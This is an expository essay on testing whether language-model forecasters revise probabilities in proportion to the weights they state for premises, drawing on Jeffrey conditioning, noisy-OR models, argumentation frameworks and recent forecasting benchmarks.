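# Do language models revise forecasts in proportion to the weight they assign premises?

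## Forecasts, premises and the question of proportion

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of assigning probabilities to future events that no formula predicts well, such as elections, wars and central bank decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now do this about as well as the best human forecasters. A model writes out its reasons along with the probability, and anyone can ask it how much each reason matters. If its answers are accurate, they should predict how far the forecast moves when someone casts doubt on a given reason.

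### How a language model arrives at a probability

Serious forecasting systems put a language model inside a program that makes it do research first, rather than simply asking it for a number. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system. Given a yes-or-no question with a deadline, the model works through a loop of at most ten steps. At each step it reads what it has gathered, reasons in writing, and chooses whether to search the web, open a page, fetch a data series or submit a final answer. It also rewrites a short record, which Murphy calls a belief state, containing a current probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. One complete run, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. The system normally makes five rollouts and averages their final probabilities.

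One of Murphy's test questions was whether WorldAtlas.com, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one rollout, the probability started at 50% and fell to 5% because the first search suggested that attempts at renaming usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% when the model submitted its forecast. The last drop came from the model's final reasoning rather than a new search result. The model combined two earlier findings, which both suggested that the site used static map images that somebody would have to redraw by hand, and treated this as the main obstacle. The site did not make the change in time. The other four rollouts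 did not identify the problem with the maps, and the average of all five was 57%.

Here a single consideration justifiably moved a forecast by 37 points, but nothing in the method guarantees that a revision will be justified. Murphy points out that the loop has only the form of Bayesian updating, the textbook rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. At each step the model writes both the evidence list and the new probability, and no formula connects them.

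In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system assigned parts of the research to subagents (copies of a model) and returned a forecast of 7% after five minutes, for $8. It cited 212 sources and gave four reasons: the variety of cold viruses, the tight timeline of the project to defeat them, doubts about whether people would bother with a preventive spray, and the lack of good data on how many colds there are. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human expert said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

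That agreement is reassuring about the 7% but much less informative about the four reasons, since forecasters can reach the same number through quite different reasoning.

### How good the forecasts are in late 2026

The newest direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets teams of AI systems against its professional human forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the ten best bots together finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Individual humans still held the top four places. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had been 20 points behind. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so a 20-point deficit means the humans gave that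 outcome roughly 22% more probability, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it about a quarter of one percent more.

An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). ForecastBench, a running benchmark of AI forecasters, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised systems had reached 68.8 by the autumn, against 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general-purpose models with no special tuning score a little over 61.

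The ForecastBench figure needs a caveat because its superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it therefore has to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, which is not how they work at their best. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where humans and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Models and human forecasters seem to be roughly at parity.

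### The running example: a rate cut by June

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain central bank will cut its interest rate by June, and the model forecasts a 62% chance. Its explanation includes falling inflation and a speech in favour of a cut by one of the bank's governors, which may have swayed some colleagues.

Each of these is a premise, or factor, meaning a claim about the world on which the forecast supposedly depends. The premises can be drawn as a causal graph, with a node for each factor and arrows running from cause to effect, ending in the forecast event. Here, inflation and the speech each have an arrow to the rate cut. The graph can go further back, for example with an arrow from energy prices to inflation. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, built such graphs to draw out what human experts believe, adding levels by repeatedly asking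 "why do I think this?" Molly calls the nodes cruxes, meaning sub-questions whose answers would change the conclusion.

Not all premises matter equally, and the importance that a model gives to one is its stated weight. This might be a rank, or a score out of ten. The most useful form for the present purpose is a pair of probabilities, one for the event if the premise is true and one for the event if it is false. Let the model in the example give these answers:

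| Premise | Probability that it is true | Chance of a cut if true | Chance of a cut if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is falling | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| The speech swayed colleagues | 60% | 66% | 56% |

Both rows are consistent with an overall forecast of 62%. Inflation is the key factor, because the chance of a cut differs by 60 points depending on whether the inflation premise holds. The speech is a minor factor, with a difference of 10 points.

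The model then receives a challenge, new text that gives reason to doubt a premise or its link to the outcome. A challenge to the key factor might be a report that the statistics office has found an error in its rent figures and that the recent fall in inflation may not be real. A challenge to the minor factor might be an article by a journalist who interviewed the other governors and found no sign that the speech had changed anyone's mind. The model reads one of these challenges and forecasts again. The update is the change in its probability.

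### What the question asks

Does a model revise its forecast more when the key factor is challenged than when the minor one is challenged equally strongly? If so, are the two revisions in proportion to the weights the model assigned those factors?

Two challenges are equally strong if each lowers the probability of its own premise by the same amount, say 20 points. Defining strength by the effect on the forecast would make the question circular. The right ratio between the two forecast revisions follows from the model's own numbers. Here it is six to one, since the differences are 60 points and 10 points. A forecaster who thinks the speech matters more than inflation may be wrong about the economics, but can still pass by revising the forecast more when the speech comes into doubt.

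With these numbers, a proportionate forecast would fall 12 points after the inflation challenge and 2 after the speech challenge. A model can miss this in several ways. If the forecast falls 7 points in both cases, the stated weights have made no difference. Falls of 7 and 5 are in the right order, but their ratio is far too small. Falls of 24 and 4 have the right ratio but are twice as large as they should be, which looks more like general overreaction than confusion about which premise matters.

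The model may also revise its forecast in response to anything that sounds like an objection. To check for this, a tester needs a placebo challenge, a text of the same length and tone that bears on no premise, such as a stern article about delays in refurbishing the bank's press room. A single before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because forecasts vary from run to run anyway. The belief state made forecasts more stable for two of the three models that Murphy tested, but even for those two, repeated rollouts on questions from prediction markets had a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is more than the 2-point revision that the speech warrants.

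### Why accuracy and calibration do not settle it

Accuracy is how close the probabilities come to what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 62% that the bank will cut scores 0.144 if it does and 0.384 if it doesn't. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

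A model can be well calibrated without being accurate overall. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with a bookmaker over 104 football matches. Gemini was the best calibrated of the four on its favoured outcomes but had the worst Brier score. Calibration is also not a fixed trait of a model. All four agents were underconfident about football, while *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found every model it tested overconfident about science, both on yes-or-no questions and on dates.

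Proportion is separate from accuracy and calibration. A model could copy the market's implied probability of a rate cut and then write a sensible economic rationale for it. It would match the market's calibration and its accuracy, which is hard to beat. But if the model were then told that the inflation figures were wrong, neither its forecast nor its rationale would change as long as the market price it was shown stayed the same. It would do well on forecasting leaderboards even though the weights it stated for its premises had no effect on its forecasts.

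The copying model exaggerates what real systems do, but not wildly. Good Judgment recounts a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's decisions about as well as the market did. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." On ForecastBench, where systems see the market price for some questions, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters that did worse than the price they were shown, and none that reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Relying on the price can be sensible, since it already reflects what traders know about inflation. But if the forecast depends mostly on the price, a list of premises headed by "falling inflation" is misleading about what would change the forecast.

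A model could also shift its forecasts in perfect proportion to the weights it states for its premises and still be badly wrong, for example if it put the chance of a cut at 95% because its data was out of date.

A more specific reason not to infer proportion from good scores is that the pair of probabilities in each row of the table answers conditional questions, such as how likely a cut is if inflation is not falling. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that the systems were still behind top superforecasters. So a model might be excellent at forecasting the 62% and rather worse at the conditional probabilities that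 are supposed to explain it.

One practical advantage of testing proportion is that nobody has to wait for the event. Anyone can now challenge the four reasons given for the forecast about respiratory infections, even though the forecast itself can't be scored until 2040.

### What readers do with the listed factors

Bright Line Watch is an academic project that monitors American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI companies with the reasoning each system gave, and lets visitors search the rationales. The page dates from mid-August, but one company's forecasts date from mid-June. A visitor in August therefore has to work out whether anything since June should change those forecasts, and the list of factors in the rationale is the obvious place to look.

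The person who asked about the rate cut is in the same position. If they have time to check only one claim, they will check the inflation data rather than the speech. If the next price figures are high, they will lower the 62% themselves without running the model again. They may also decide whether to trust the forecast by asking whether inflation seems like the right factor to emphasise. These judgements will be unreliable if the forecast actually depends on something else. Harford remarks that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification", and a plausible list of factors would keep a reader from noticing that the forecast depends on something else.

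Suppose, then, that a tester runs the experiment and the 62% falls by 7 points whichever premise the challenge hits. There are three main views of what stated weights are worth in the face of results like that:

- Stated weights are informative self-reports, so a model that ranks inflation above the speech is giving real if imperfect information about what its forecast depends on, and a flat result may reflect a poor test.
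- Stated weights do not describe what drives the forecast: the model produces a respectable account of how rate decisions work, while the number comes from somewhere else.
- The weights are sound and the fault lies in updating, because the model has a reasonable picture of what matters but fails to carry a change in one premise through to the final probability.

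## How far a forecast should move when a premise is challenged

The six-to-one ratio in the rate-cut example follows from a short calculation. Call the forecast event Y (the bank cuts by June) and the premise F (inflation is falling), and write p for the probability of F. Either F is true or it isn't, so the probability of Y is an average of its probabilities in those two cases, with each case counting in proportion to how likely it is:

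P(Y) = p × P(Y | F) + (1 − p) × P(Y | not F)

The vertical bar means "given". With p at 0.7 and conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%.

Suppose a challenge changes p and nothing else. Subtracting the old forecast from the new one leaves

change in P(Y) = change in p × [P(Y | F) − P(Y | not F)]

The difference in square brackets is the stated weight, which is 60 points for inflation. The result is the implied update, the revision that follows by arithmetic from the model's own probabilities.

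The comparison is cleaner if both premises start out equally likely. So let the speech premise now have a probability of 70% too, with a 65% chance of a cut if it is true and 55% if it is false. The forecast is still 62% and the weight is still 10 points. A challenge then lowers one premise or the other to 40%:

| | Inflation (key factor) | Speech (minor factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut if true | 80% | 65% |
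| Chance of a cut if false | 20% | 55% |
| Forecast with the premise at 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Forecast with the premise at 40% | 44% | 59% |
| Implied update | −18 points | −3 points |

All this assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and they may not be. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that early language models gave an event and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. People have similar trouble. Molly describes an expert who first puts a statement at 10%, then thinks about a related question and gets 13% after recombining the parts. The size of the implied update doesn't depend on the starting forecast, so if a model forecasts 62% directly but its conditional probabilities imply 58%, the implied update is still 18 points. But the model might switch from one figure to the other when it forecasts again, which would look like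 a 4-point response to the challenge. A placebo challenge should reveal this kind of switch.

### Jeffrey conditioning and its assumption

Philosophers call this kind of revision Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey. The ordinary Bayesian rule covers cases where someone becomes certain of the evidence, so that p goes to 1, and Jeffrey wanted a rule for cases where they remain uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells his example of a gambler who believes that a horse called Mudrunner excels on muddy courses. The gambler sees a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, and therefore that Mudrunner will win, without being sure of either.

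The formula assumes that both conditional probabilities stay fixed while p changes, so the gambler's opinion of how Mudrunner runs in mud stays the same. Philosophers call this assumption Rigidity. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give it as the condition under which Jeffrey's rule is valid. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as they can, and show that Jeffrey conditioning violates this principle unless one assumes Rigidity.

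A decent argument supports the assumption in ordinary cases. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2015), in *Belief revision generalized*, derive Jeffrey's rule from the requirements that revised beliefs incorporate what the person has learnt and that beliefs on which the new information has no bearing stay the same. A report of an error in the rent figures bears on whether inflation is falling, but not on what the bank would do if it were, so the 80% should not change.

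But news often has more than one implication. Suppose the report adds that several governors asked for the review because they wanted grounds to delay a cut. Then a cut looks less likely even if inflation is falling, say 70% rather than 80%. With p at 0.4, the forecast should now fall 22 points, to 40%. A tester who expected a fall of 18 points would wrongly record an overreaction. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that Rigidity can fail when a change in one belief gives grounds for changing a conditional belief, and concludes that conditioning methods are tools of judgement rather than valid rules of inference.

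Jonathan Weisberg's objection, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, matters for tests with several rounds. Suppose someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. Learning that the lighting is tricky should now reduce that confidence, although it would have made no difference before the person looked. Jeffrey conditioning on the bean's colour can't produce this pattern, because if the lighting was irrelevant to the colour before the update, it stays irrelevant afterwards. Similarly, in the rate-cut case, the fact that a newspaper often gets statistics wrong has no bearing on inflation until the newspaper runs a story about the rent figures. After that, it is a reason to move p most of the way back to its earlier value. So the formula can handle a challenge, but it can handle a rebuttal of that challenge only if the tester includes the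 newspaper's reliability in the causal graph.

The right update also depends on how the text came to exist. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a "naive" description of a problem, which lists only the possible facts, from a fuller one that includes how the information reached the person. It argues that Jeffrey conditioning on the naive description is appropriate in few non-trivial situations. The problem is acute in tests of language models, because a tester may have written the article to order. If the model treats the article as one the tester would have written whether or not inflation was falling, the article is no evidence, so p should not change and the implied update is zero, whatever the weight. Asking the model for p again after the challenge is therefore much safer than assuming that a forceful article lowered it by 30 points.

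### Why the key factor need not move the forecast most

Suppose the model is 98% sure that inflation is falling, and that premise still has a weight of 60 points. A challenge lowers the model's confidence to 95%. The forecast falls from 78.8% to 77%, a drop of 1.8 points, compared with 3 points after the speech challenge. A reader who saw only the two revisions might conclude that the model gives the speech more weight than falling inflation.

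The comparison may be fair even though one premise fell by 3 points and the other by 30, because the two challenges might contain equally good evidence. The evidence that takes the speech premise from 70% to 40% divides its odds by 3.5, from 7 to 3 in favour down to 2 to 3. Evidence that divides the odds of a 98% premise by the same factor lowers it only to about 93%, and the forecast then falls 2.8 points, still slightly less than for the speech. So "equally strong" can mean either an equal fall in the premise's probability or an equal effect on its odds. The revisions are proportional to the weights only when the fall in probability is equal. A model is plausibly surest of its key premises, so this could come up often.

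Redundancy is another complication. Suppose falling inflation and a collapse in bank lending would each probably be enough to cause a rate cut. A standard way to model this is the noisy-OR, in which each cause that is present has an independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs unless they all fail. If both causes are present and each has an 80% chance of producing a cut, the chance of a cut is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. With only one cause present, it is still 80%.

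A model can correctly call falling inflation a powerful cause and still be right to move its forecast only slightly when inflation turns out not to be falling. In this setup, falling inflation has a strength of 80 points but a weight of only 16, because the other cause, a collapse in lending, would probably produce the same outcome without it. Asking a model for an importance score out of ten would probably measure the strength, while asking for the pair of conditional probabilities should measure the weight. Weights also change during a test. Once falling inflation has been ruled out, the weight of the collapse in lending rises from 16 points to 80. Removing either cause alone therefore lowers the original 96% forecast by 16 points, whereas removing both lowers it to zero.

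The forecast would not really fall to zero, because central banks also cut rates for reasons that nobody listed. The noisy-OR represents this with a "leak", the chance that the effect occurs without any of the named causes. With a leak of 0.5, removing one of the two causes lowers the forecast only from 98% to 90%. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), which fits noisy-OR models to language models' causal judgements, notes that a leak can be legitimate when a task involves real uncertainty about unobserved causes. Its prompts did not tell the models whether to consider unmentioned causes. Forecasting prompts usually don't either, so an update that looks too small may just reflect a large leak.

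*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested language models on a related pattern of reasoning called explaining away. When an effect has occurred and could have had two causes, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. The difference was about 0.1 for people and considerably larger for most models, and it grew in many models when they reasoned in writing first. If each cause is present half the time and produces the effect with probability 0.8, and nothing else can produce it, the correct difference is about 0.45. Most models also correctly treated the two causes as independent before the effect was known, though a minority let the presence of one cause raise the probability of the other. These were small puzzles with the causal structure given in advance, and a forecast about a central bank is much messier. Still, the results make it less likely that a flat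 response to challenges comes from an inability to reason about competing causes.

### Doubting a link rather than a fact

An article might concede that inflation is falling and argue that the bank will wait for wage data anyway. This leaves p alone and lowers P(Y | F). Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, an earlier version of the same work, call the learning of a new conditional probability Adams revision. If P(Y | not F) stays fixed, the arithmetic is

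change in P(Y) = p × change in P(Y | F)

In this case, the size of the revision should not depend on the premise's weight. If the article lowers the chance of a cut given falling inflation (the key factor) from 80% to 60%, the forecast should fall by 14 points. If a different article lowers the chance of a cut given a persuasive speech (the minor factor) from 65% to 45%, the forecast should also fall by 14 points, so a model is right to respond identically to both.

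The six-to-one ratio returns if challenges count as equally strong when they remove the same fraction of each link. Halving the inflation link by reducing 80% to 50% lowers the forecast by 21 points, while halving the speech link by reducing 65% to 60% lowers it by 3.5. A tester can defend either definition of strength but has to pick one before looking at the results.

The right revision is even harder to determine if the article argues that the bank ignores inflation. The two conditional probabilities should then be equal, but an article that only calls inflation irrelevant doesn't establish their shared value. If both become 62%, the forecast shouldn't move, even though its key factor now has no weight. If both become 20%, the forecast should fall by 42 points. A model that stays at 62% after reading the article may therefore have understood it.

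Many real challenges cast doubt on both the premise and its link to the outcome. Lowering p to 0.4 takes 18 points off the forecast, and lowering P(Y | F) to 60% takes off 14, but doing both takes off 26 rather than 32, because the link matters less when the premise is less likely to be true. Dietrich and colleagues show that, if the new beliefs rule nothing out, one can reach them in two steps, changing the probabilities of the premises and the conditional probabilities in either order. A tester who asks again for p and both conditional probabilities can therefore calculate what the forecast should be on the model's new numbers, without guessing whether the article challenged the premise, the link or both.

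Some challenges contain no new facts, only an argument missing from the model's earlier reasoning. The formula doesn't cover these, and they are awkward for Bayesian theory in general. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity after working out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and the standard reply is that Einstein learnt a logical fact about what the theory implied. The last drop in Murphy's WorldAtlas forecast was similar, since no new search result prompted it.

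### Percentage points and odds

So far every revision has been in percentage points, because the formula is linear in probabilities. Forecasters often prefer odds, or their logarithm (log-odds), since the step from 4% to 1% seems much bigger than the step from 54% to 51%. Which of two revisions is larger can depend on the scale. A fall from 62% to 44% is 18 points and roughly halves the odds, while a fall from 4% to 1% is 3 points but divides the odds by about four.

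When two challenges lower the same forecast from the same starting point, percentage points and log-odds always rank the two drops in the same order and may give nearly the same ratio between them. In the rate-cut example, the ratio is 6 in percentage points and 5.8 in log-odds. The two scales can give conflicting results when a tester pools results across questions or compares a rise with a fall. For example, a rise from 90% to 97% is smaller than a fall from 90% to 80% in percentage points but larger in log-odds. Percentage points are the natural choice for checking the implied update, while log-odds are better for noticing that a model has treated a 4% risk and a 1% risk as the same.

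### Weight and value of information

When a tester asks which premise matters most, a model could reasonably name the one with the greatest weight or the one most worth looking up. The value of information is how much a forecaster can expect to gain from finding out whether a premise is true, and it depends on both the premise's weight and its uncertainty. Molly looks for cruxes with high weight and high uncertainty, and measures them by mutual information, which is zero if the premise and the outcome are unrelated and grows as knowing one makes the other easier to predict.

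Here is how three premises compare, in percentage points except for the last column:

| Premise | Weight | Revision if it proves true | Revision if it proves false | Average size of revision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, at 70% | 60 | +18 | −42 | 25.2 | 0.236 bits |
| Inflation, at 98% | 60 | +1.2 | −58.8 | 2.4 | 0.023 bits |
| Speech, at 70% | 10 | +3 | −7 | 4.2 | 0.006 bits |

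The inflation premise has the same weight in the first two rows, but checking it is worth far less when the model is already 98% sure of it. At that level of confidence, the average size of the revision ranks it below the speech. Mutual information ranks it above the speech, because that measure counts a small chance of a huge surprise more heavily. The model would have to be about 99.5% sure of the inflation premise before mutual information ranked it below the speech.

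A model might therefore put "inflation is falling" near the bottom of its list because hardly anyone doubts it, then cut its forecast sharply when a challenge shows the premise to be false. That revision would be inconsistent with a list ranked by weight, but not with one ranked by what was worth checking. "Important" could mean either, which is a good reason to ask for conditional probabilities instead.

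### Why expected updates are zero

The table also illustrates a general rule that forecasters should expect their future forecast, on average and by their own probabilities, to equal their current one. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. If the inflation premise starts at 70%, there is a 70% chance that learning the truth will raise the forecast by 18 points and a 30% chance that it will lower it by 42, so the average revision is zero. A forecaster who expects to be at 50% tomorrow, on average, after seeing more evidence should already be at 50% today rather than 62%.

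This holds for partial evidence too. Suppose the statistics office is about to publish a review of its rent figures, and the model assigns a one-in-four chance that the review will lower the probability of the inflation premise to 40%. A clean review must then raise it to 80% to keep the average at 70%. The forecast would fall to 44% after a bad review and rise to 68% after a clean one. If a model would lower its forecast after a bad review but leave it unchanged after a clean one, its current forecast is too high.

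We can use the rule to detect predictable drift without knowing the right answer. The Martingale Score does this for language models by testing whether a model's initial probability predicts the direction of its later revisions.

But the martingale property only requires updates to average zero. Each update must also be the right size, which the property doesn't guarantee. A model that never revises its forecast satisfies it. So does a model that lowers its forecast by 7 points or raises it by 2.3 after the rent review, and does the same after a review of how persuasive the speech was, whatever weights it stated for the two premises. The rises and falls average out for each premise.

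A run of downward revisions in an experiment does not prove a violation either. If a tester sends only challenges and no supporting evidence, forecasts should fall on average. The property concerns the evidence the model predicts it will read, and the model had no reason to predict only challenges. If it did have a reason, it should give each new challenge less credence.

### Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks

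The formula needs conditional probabilities, which many people find hard to give. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) proposes a less demanding set of rules that tie a person's forecast to their votes on arguments. A debate begins with a proposed forecast, such as a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics will not go ahead in 2020. Participants add reasons to increase or decrease it, then arguments for and against those reasons. They vote only on these lower-level arguments, from 0 to 1. An algorithm uses each participant's votes to score the reasons, starting each at 0.5. The participant's confidence score, from −1 to 1, is the average score of the reasons to increase the forecast minus the average score of the reasons to decrease it.

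There are three constraints on the person's own forecast:

- If the confidence score is negative, the forecast must be below the proposed one.
- If the confidence score is positive, the forecast must be above the proposed one.
- The change, as a fraction of the proposed forecast, must not exceed the size of the confidence score.

The platform blocks a forecast that breaks any of them. The person can then change the forecast, change the votes or add new arguments.

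Suppose the proposed forecast is a 62% chance of a rate cut, and one reason to decrease it is that the rent figures are wrong. Someone who votes 0.8 on an argument for this reason and 0.2 on an argument against it gives the reason a score of 0.8. If the only reason to increase the forecast stays at 0.5, the person's confidence score is −0.3, and they may go as low as 43.4%. The third constraint therefore allows the 18-point fall that Jeffrey's rule implies, but it also allows a fall of half a point, because it limits how far the forecast can move without requiring a minimum change. Irwin and colleagues left out a minimum on purpose, because someone might agree with every argument and still think the issue minor for the question as a whole.

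That is a fair reason, but it also means the framework can't test proportionality. The votes record whether people accept an argument, but nothing records how much the outcome depends on it. If a reason about the speech received the same votes, the permitted range would be the same. Someone could lower the forecast by 18 points over the speech and by 1 point over inflation without breaking any rule.

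The ceiling also depends on how someone words the question, because it is relative to the proposed forecast. Raising the chance of a cut from 10% to 20% takes a confidence score of 1, the maximum. Lowering the chance of no cut from 90% to 80% is the same revision, but it takes a score of only −0.11.

Irwin and colleagues evaluated the framework by simulating four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with 698 forecasts by 242 users. Software inferred the users' votes from their comments and recorded 0.5 for any argument a user hadn't mentioned, which was the most common case. The constraints blocked 82% of the forecasts, and the simulation replaced each with the nearest permitted one. More than half of the violations were of the ceiling. Brier scores improved in three of the four debates and got worse in the other. By the paper's own figures, the overall score fell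 from 0.217 to 0.204, an improvement of about 6%, which doesn't support the average improvement of 33% that the paper reports.

Even the 6% may have little to do with rationality. The proposed forecast in each simulated debate was the average of the users' forecasts at the time, so every replacement moved a user's forecast closer to the average. This usually improves the typical individual's score, regardless of what anyone thinks of the arguments.

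*Argumentative Forecasting* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) briefly reports a small study with live participants. The group that used the platform had a 21% lower Brier score than a control group that debated in a chatroom, contributed 151% more arguments and proposals, and made 57% more forecasts. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. The platform group had a visual map of the debate as well as constraints that could block forecasts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of blocking forecasts from the effect of better-organised discussion. The results are encouraging about structured argument, but they don't show whether people revised their forecasts in proportion to the weight they assigned premises.

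*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents a later version, which also sets no upper limit on how far a forecast should move. It tests only whether a forecast is on the same side of a threshold, such as 50%, as the balance of the forecaster's arguments. Gorur and colleagues applied this test to four older and mostly small language models, which judged 2,923 possible answers to 595 forecasting questions. The models were right 69% to 77% of the time. When each model generated one argument for and one against, and only the forecasts that matched the balance of the two were kept, accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%, but roughly half the forecasts were discarded. If each question had one correct answer, about 80% of the possible answers were wrong, so a forecaster who said no to everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Accuracy may also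 have risen because the remaining forecasts were about easier questions, where a model's arguments and its first guess are more likely to agree.

Gorur and colleagues then asked people about forecasts by a fictitious forecaster called Alex, whose votes on the arguments were visible. Participants who had passed the attention checks made 184 judgements. They agreed with Alex's forecast in 120 of them, but the forecast passed the formal test in only 56. In 76 cases, they accepted a forecast that failed the test. If readers so often accept forecasts that go against their own arguments, they are unlikely to notice one that moves in the right direction by the wrong amount.

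## Getting a causal graph and its weights from a language model

To calculate an implied update, a tester first needs the model's premises, the arrows between them and some probabilities. Testers usually ask the model for these in that order, and each request can go wrong in a different way.

### Asking for factors

One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gives the model a forecasting question and has it map the causes, from current conditions through any intermediate steps to the event. The model then judges how certain each link is and looks for the cruxes among them. Another prompt requires premises to be objective facts, stated without reference to any forecaster, so a news report could cast doubt on each one. This requirement may also discourage the model from listing "most economists expect a cut", even though that expectation could be a large part of why the model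 forecast 62%.

In *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026) took factors from documents written by a model instead of asking it for them directly. The model wrote 100 analytical documents about the effect of President Trump's deal-making on Japan's economy. Software extracted the events in each document, merged differently worded versions of the same event, and searched for causal structure based on which events appeared together. The researchers call the result a "hypothesis map" and do not claim that it describes the real economy. The map partly reflects how analysts write. For example, one of its 30 events was the monitoring of US policy changes, which sounds more like advice from the end of an analyst's report than an economic force.

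The merging step is still worth copying. If a model lists "inflation is falling" and "price pressures are easing" as separate premises, challenging only one of them may barely move the forecast, even if the forecast depends heavily on inflation.

### Asking for arrows

Language models tend to draw too many arrows in causal graphs. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models with publicly downloadable parameters whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs from six published causal graphs. Some pairs were linked only indirectly. Exposure to a virus, for example, causes a positive test only through infection, so the graph should have no arrow from exposure to the test. The models wrongly drew a direct arrow for 40% of indirect pairs and for 36% of pairs in which the causation ran the other way. In over 80% of these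 errors, the model's stated confidence was at least 80%. Larger models did better on most of the graphs, but only slightly better on the biggest ones. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

People make a similar mistake. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who observed a chain of three variables often came to believe in a direct link from the first to the last.

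A spurious arrow can spoil a test of proportion. Suppose energy prices affect the rate decision only through inflation, and the model's probability that inflation is falling is 80% if energy prices are falling and 40% if they aren't. Weights multiply along a chain, so if inflation has a weight of 60 points, energy prices have a weight of 0.4 × 60, or 24 points. If the model also draws an arrow straight from energy prices to the rate cut, the tester can no longer calculate the weight from the chain. The extra arrow also means that a challenge to the energy premise should still move the forecast after the statistics office has confirmed beyond doubt that inflation is falling, when otherwise it should have no effect.

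The shape of the graph also depends on how the tester asks for it. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026), asking for causal chains in a single pass produced the sparsest graphs, with relatively long paths. Pooling several graphs produced more loops, which a standard causal graph can't contain. A tester who wants to know whether energy prices act directly or through inflation should therefore ask in more than one way.

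### Asking for weights

Here is what each form of weight would let a tester predict in the rate-cut example, if both premises start at 70% and a challenge lowers one of them to 40%:

| Form of weight | The model's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Inflation first, speech second | The inflation challenge moves the forecast more |
| Score from 0 to 1 | Inflation 0.9, speech 0.3 | It moves the forecast more, and three times as much if scores are proportional to effects |
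| Conditional probabilities | Inflation 80% and 20%, speech 65% and 55% | The forecast falls 18 points for inflation and 3 for the speech |

A rank is compatible with almost any pair of revisions in the right order, even 18 points and 17.

Scores can stand for quite different things, even though they look more precise. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) prompts the model for the probability that a link exists and, separately, for its confidence in the link's direction. *CHAIN* (2026), a forecasting system, has the model score how well a text supports a causal link and tells it that this score is not the forecast probability. *WorldReasoner* (2026) separates the strength of a link from confidence in it. A model could assign a 95% probability to the speech having some influence on the governors and also rate that influence as tiny. If a prompt requests "importance from 0 to 1" without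 defining importance, the model could answer 0.95 or 0.05.

Only conditional probabilities yield an implied update. They also let the tester check whether the model's answers are consistent with its forecast.

The drawback is the number of questions. For ten premises, the tester needs 20 conditional probabilities to cover each premise separately, but 1,024 to get the chance of a cut under every combination of true and false premises. With only the 20, the tester can't predict the response when two premises are challenged at once, because either premise might make the other redundant.

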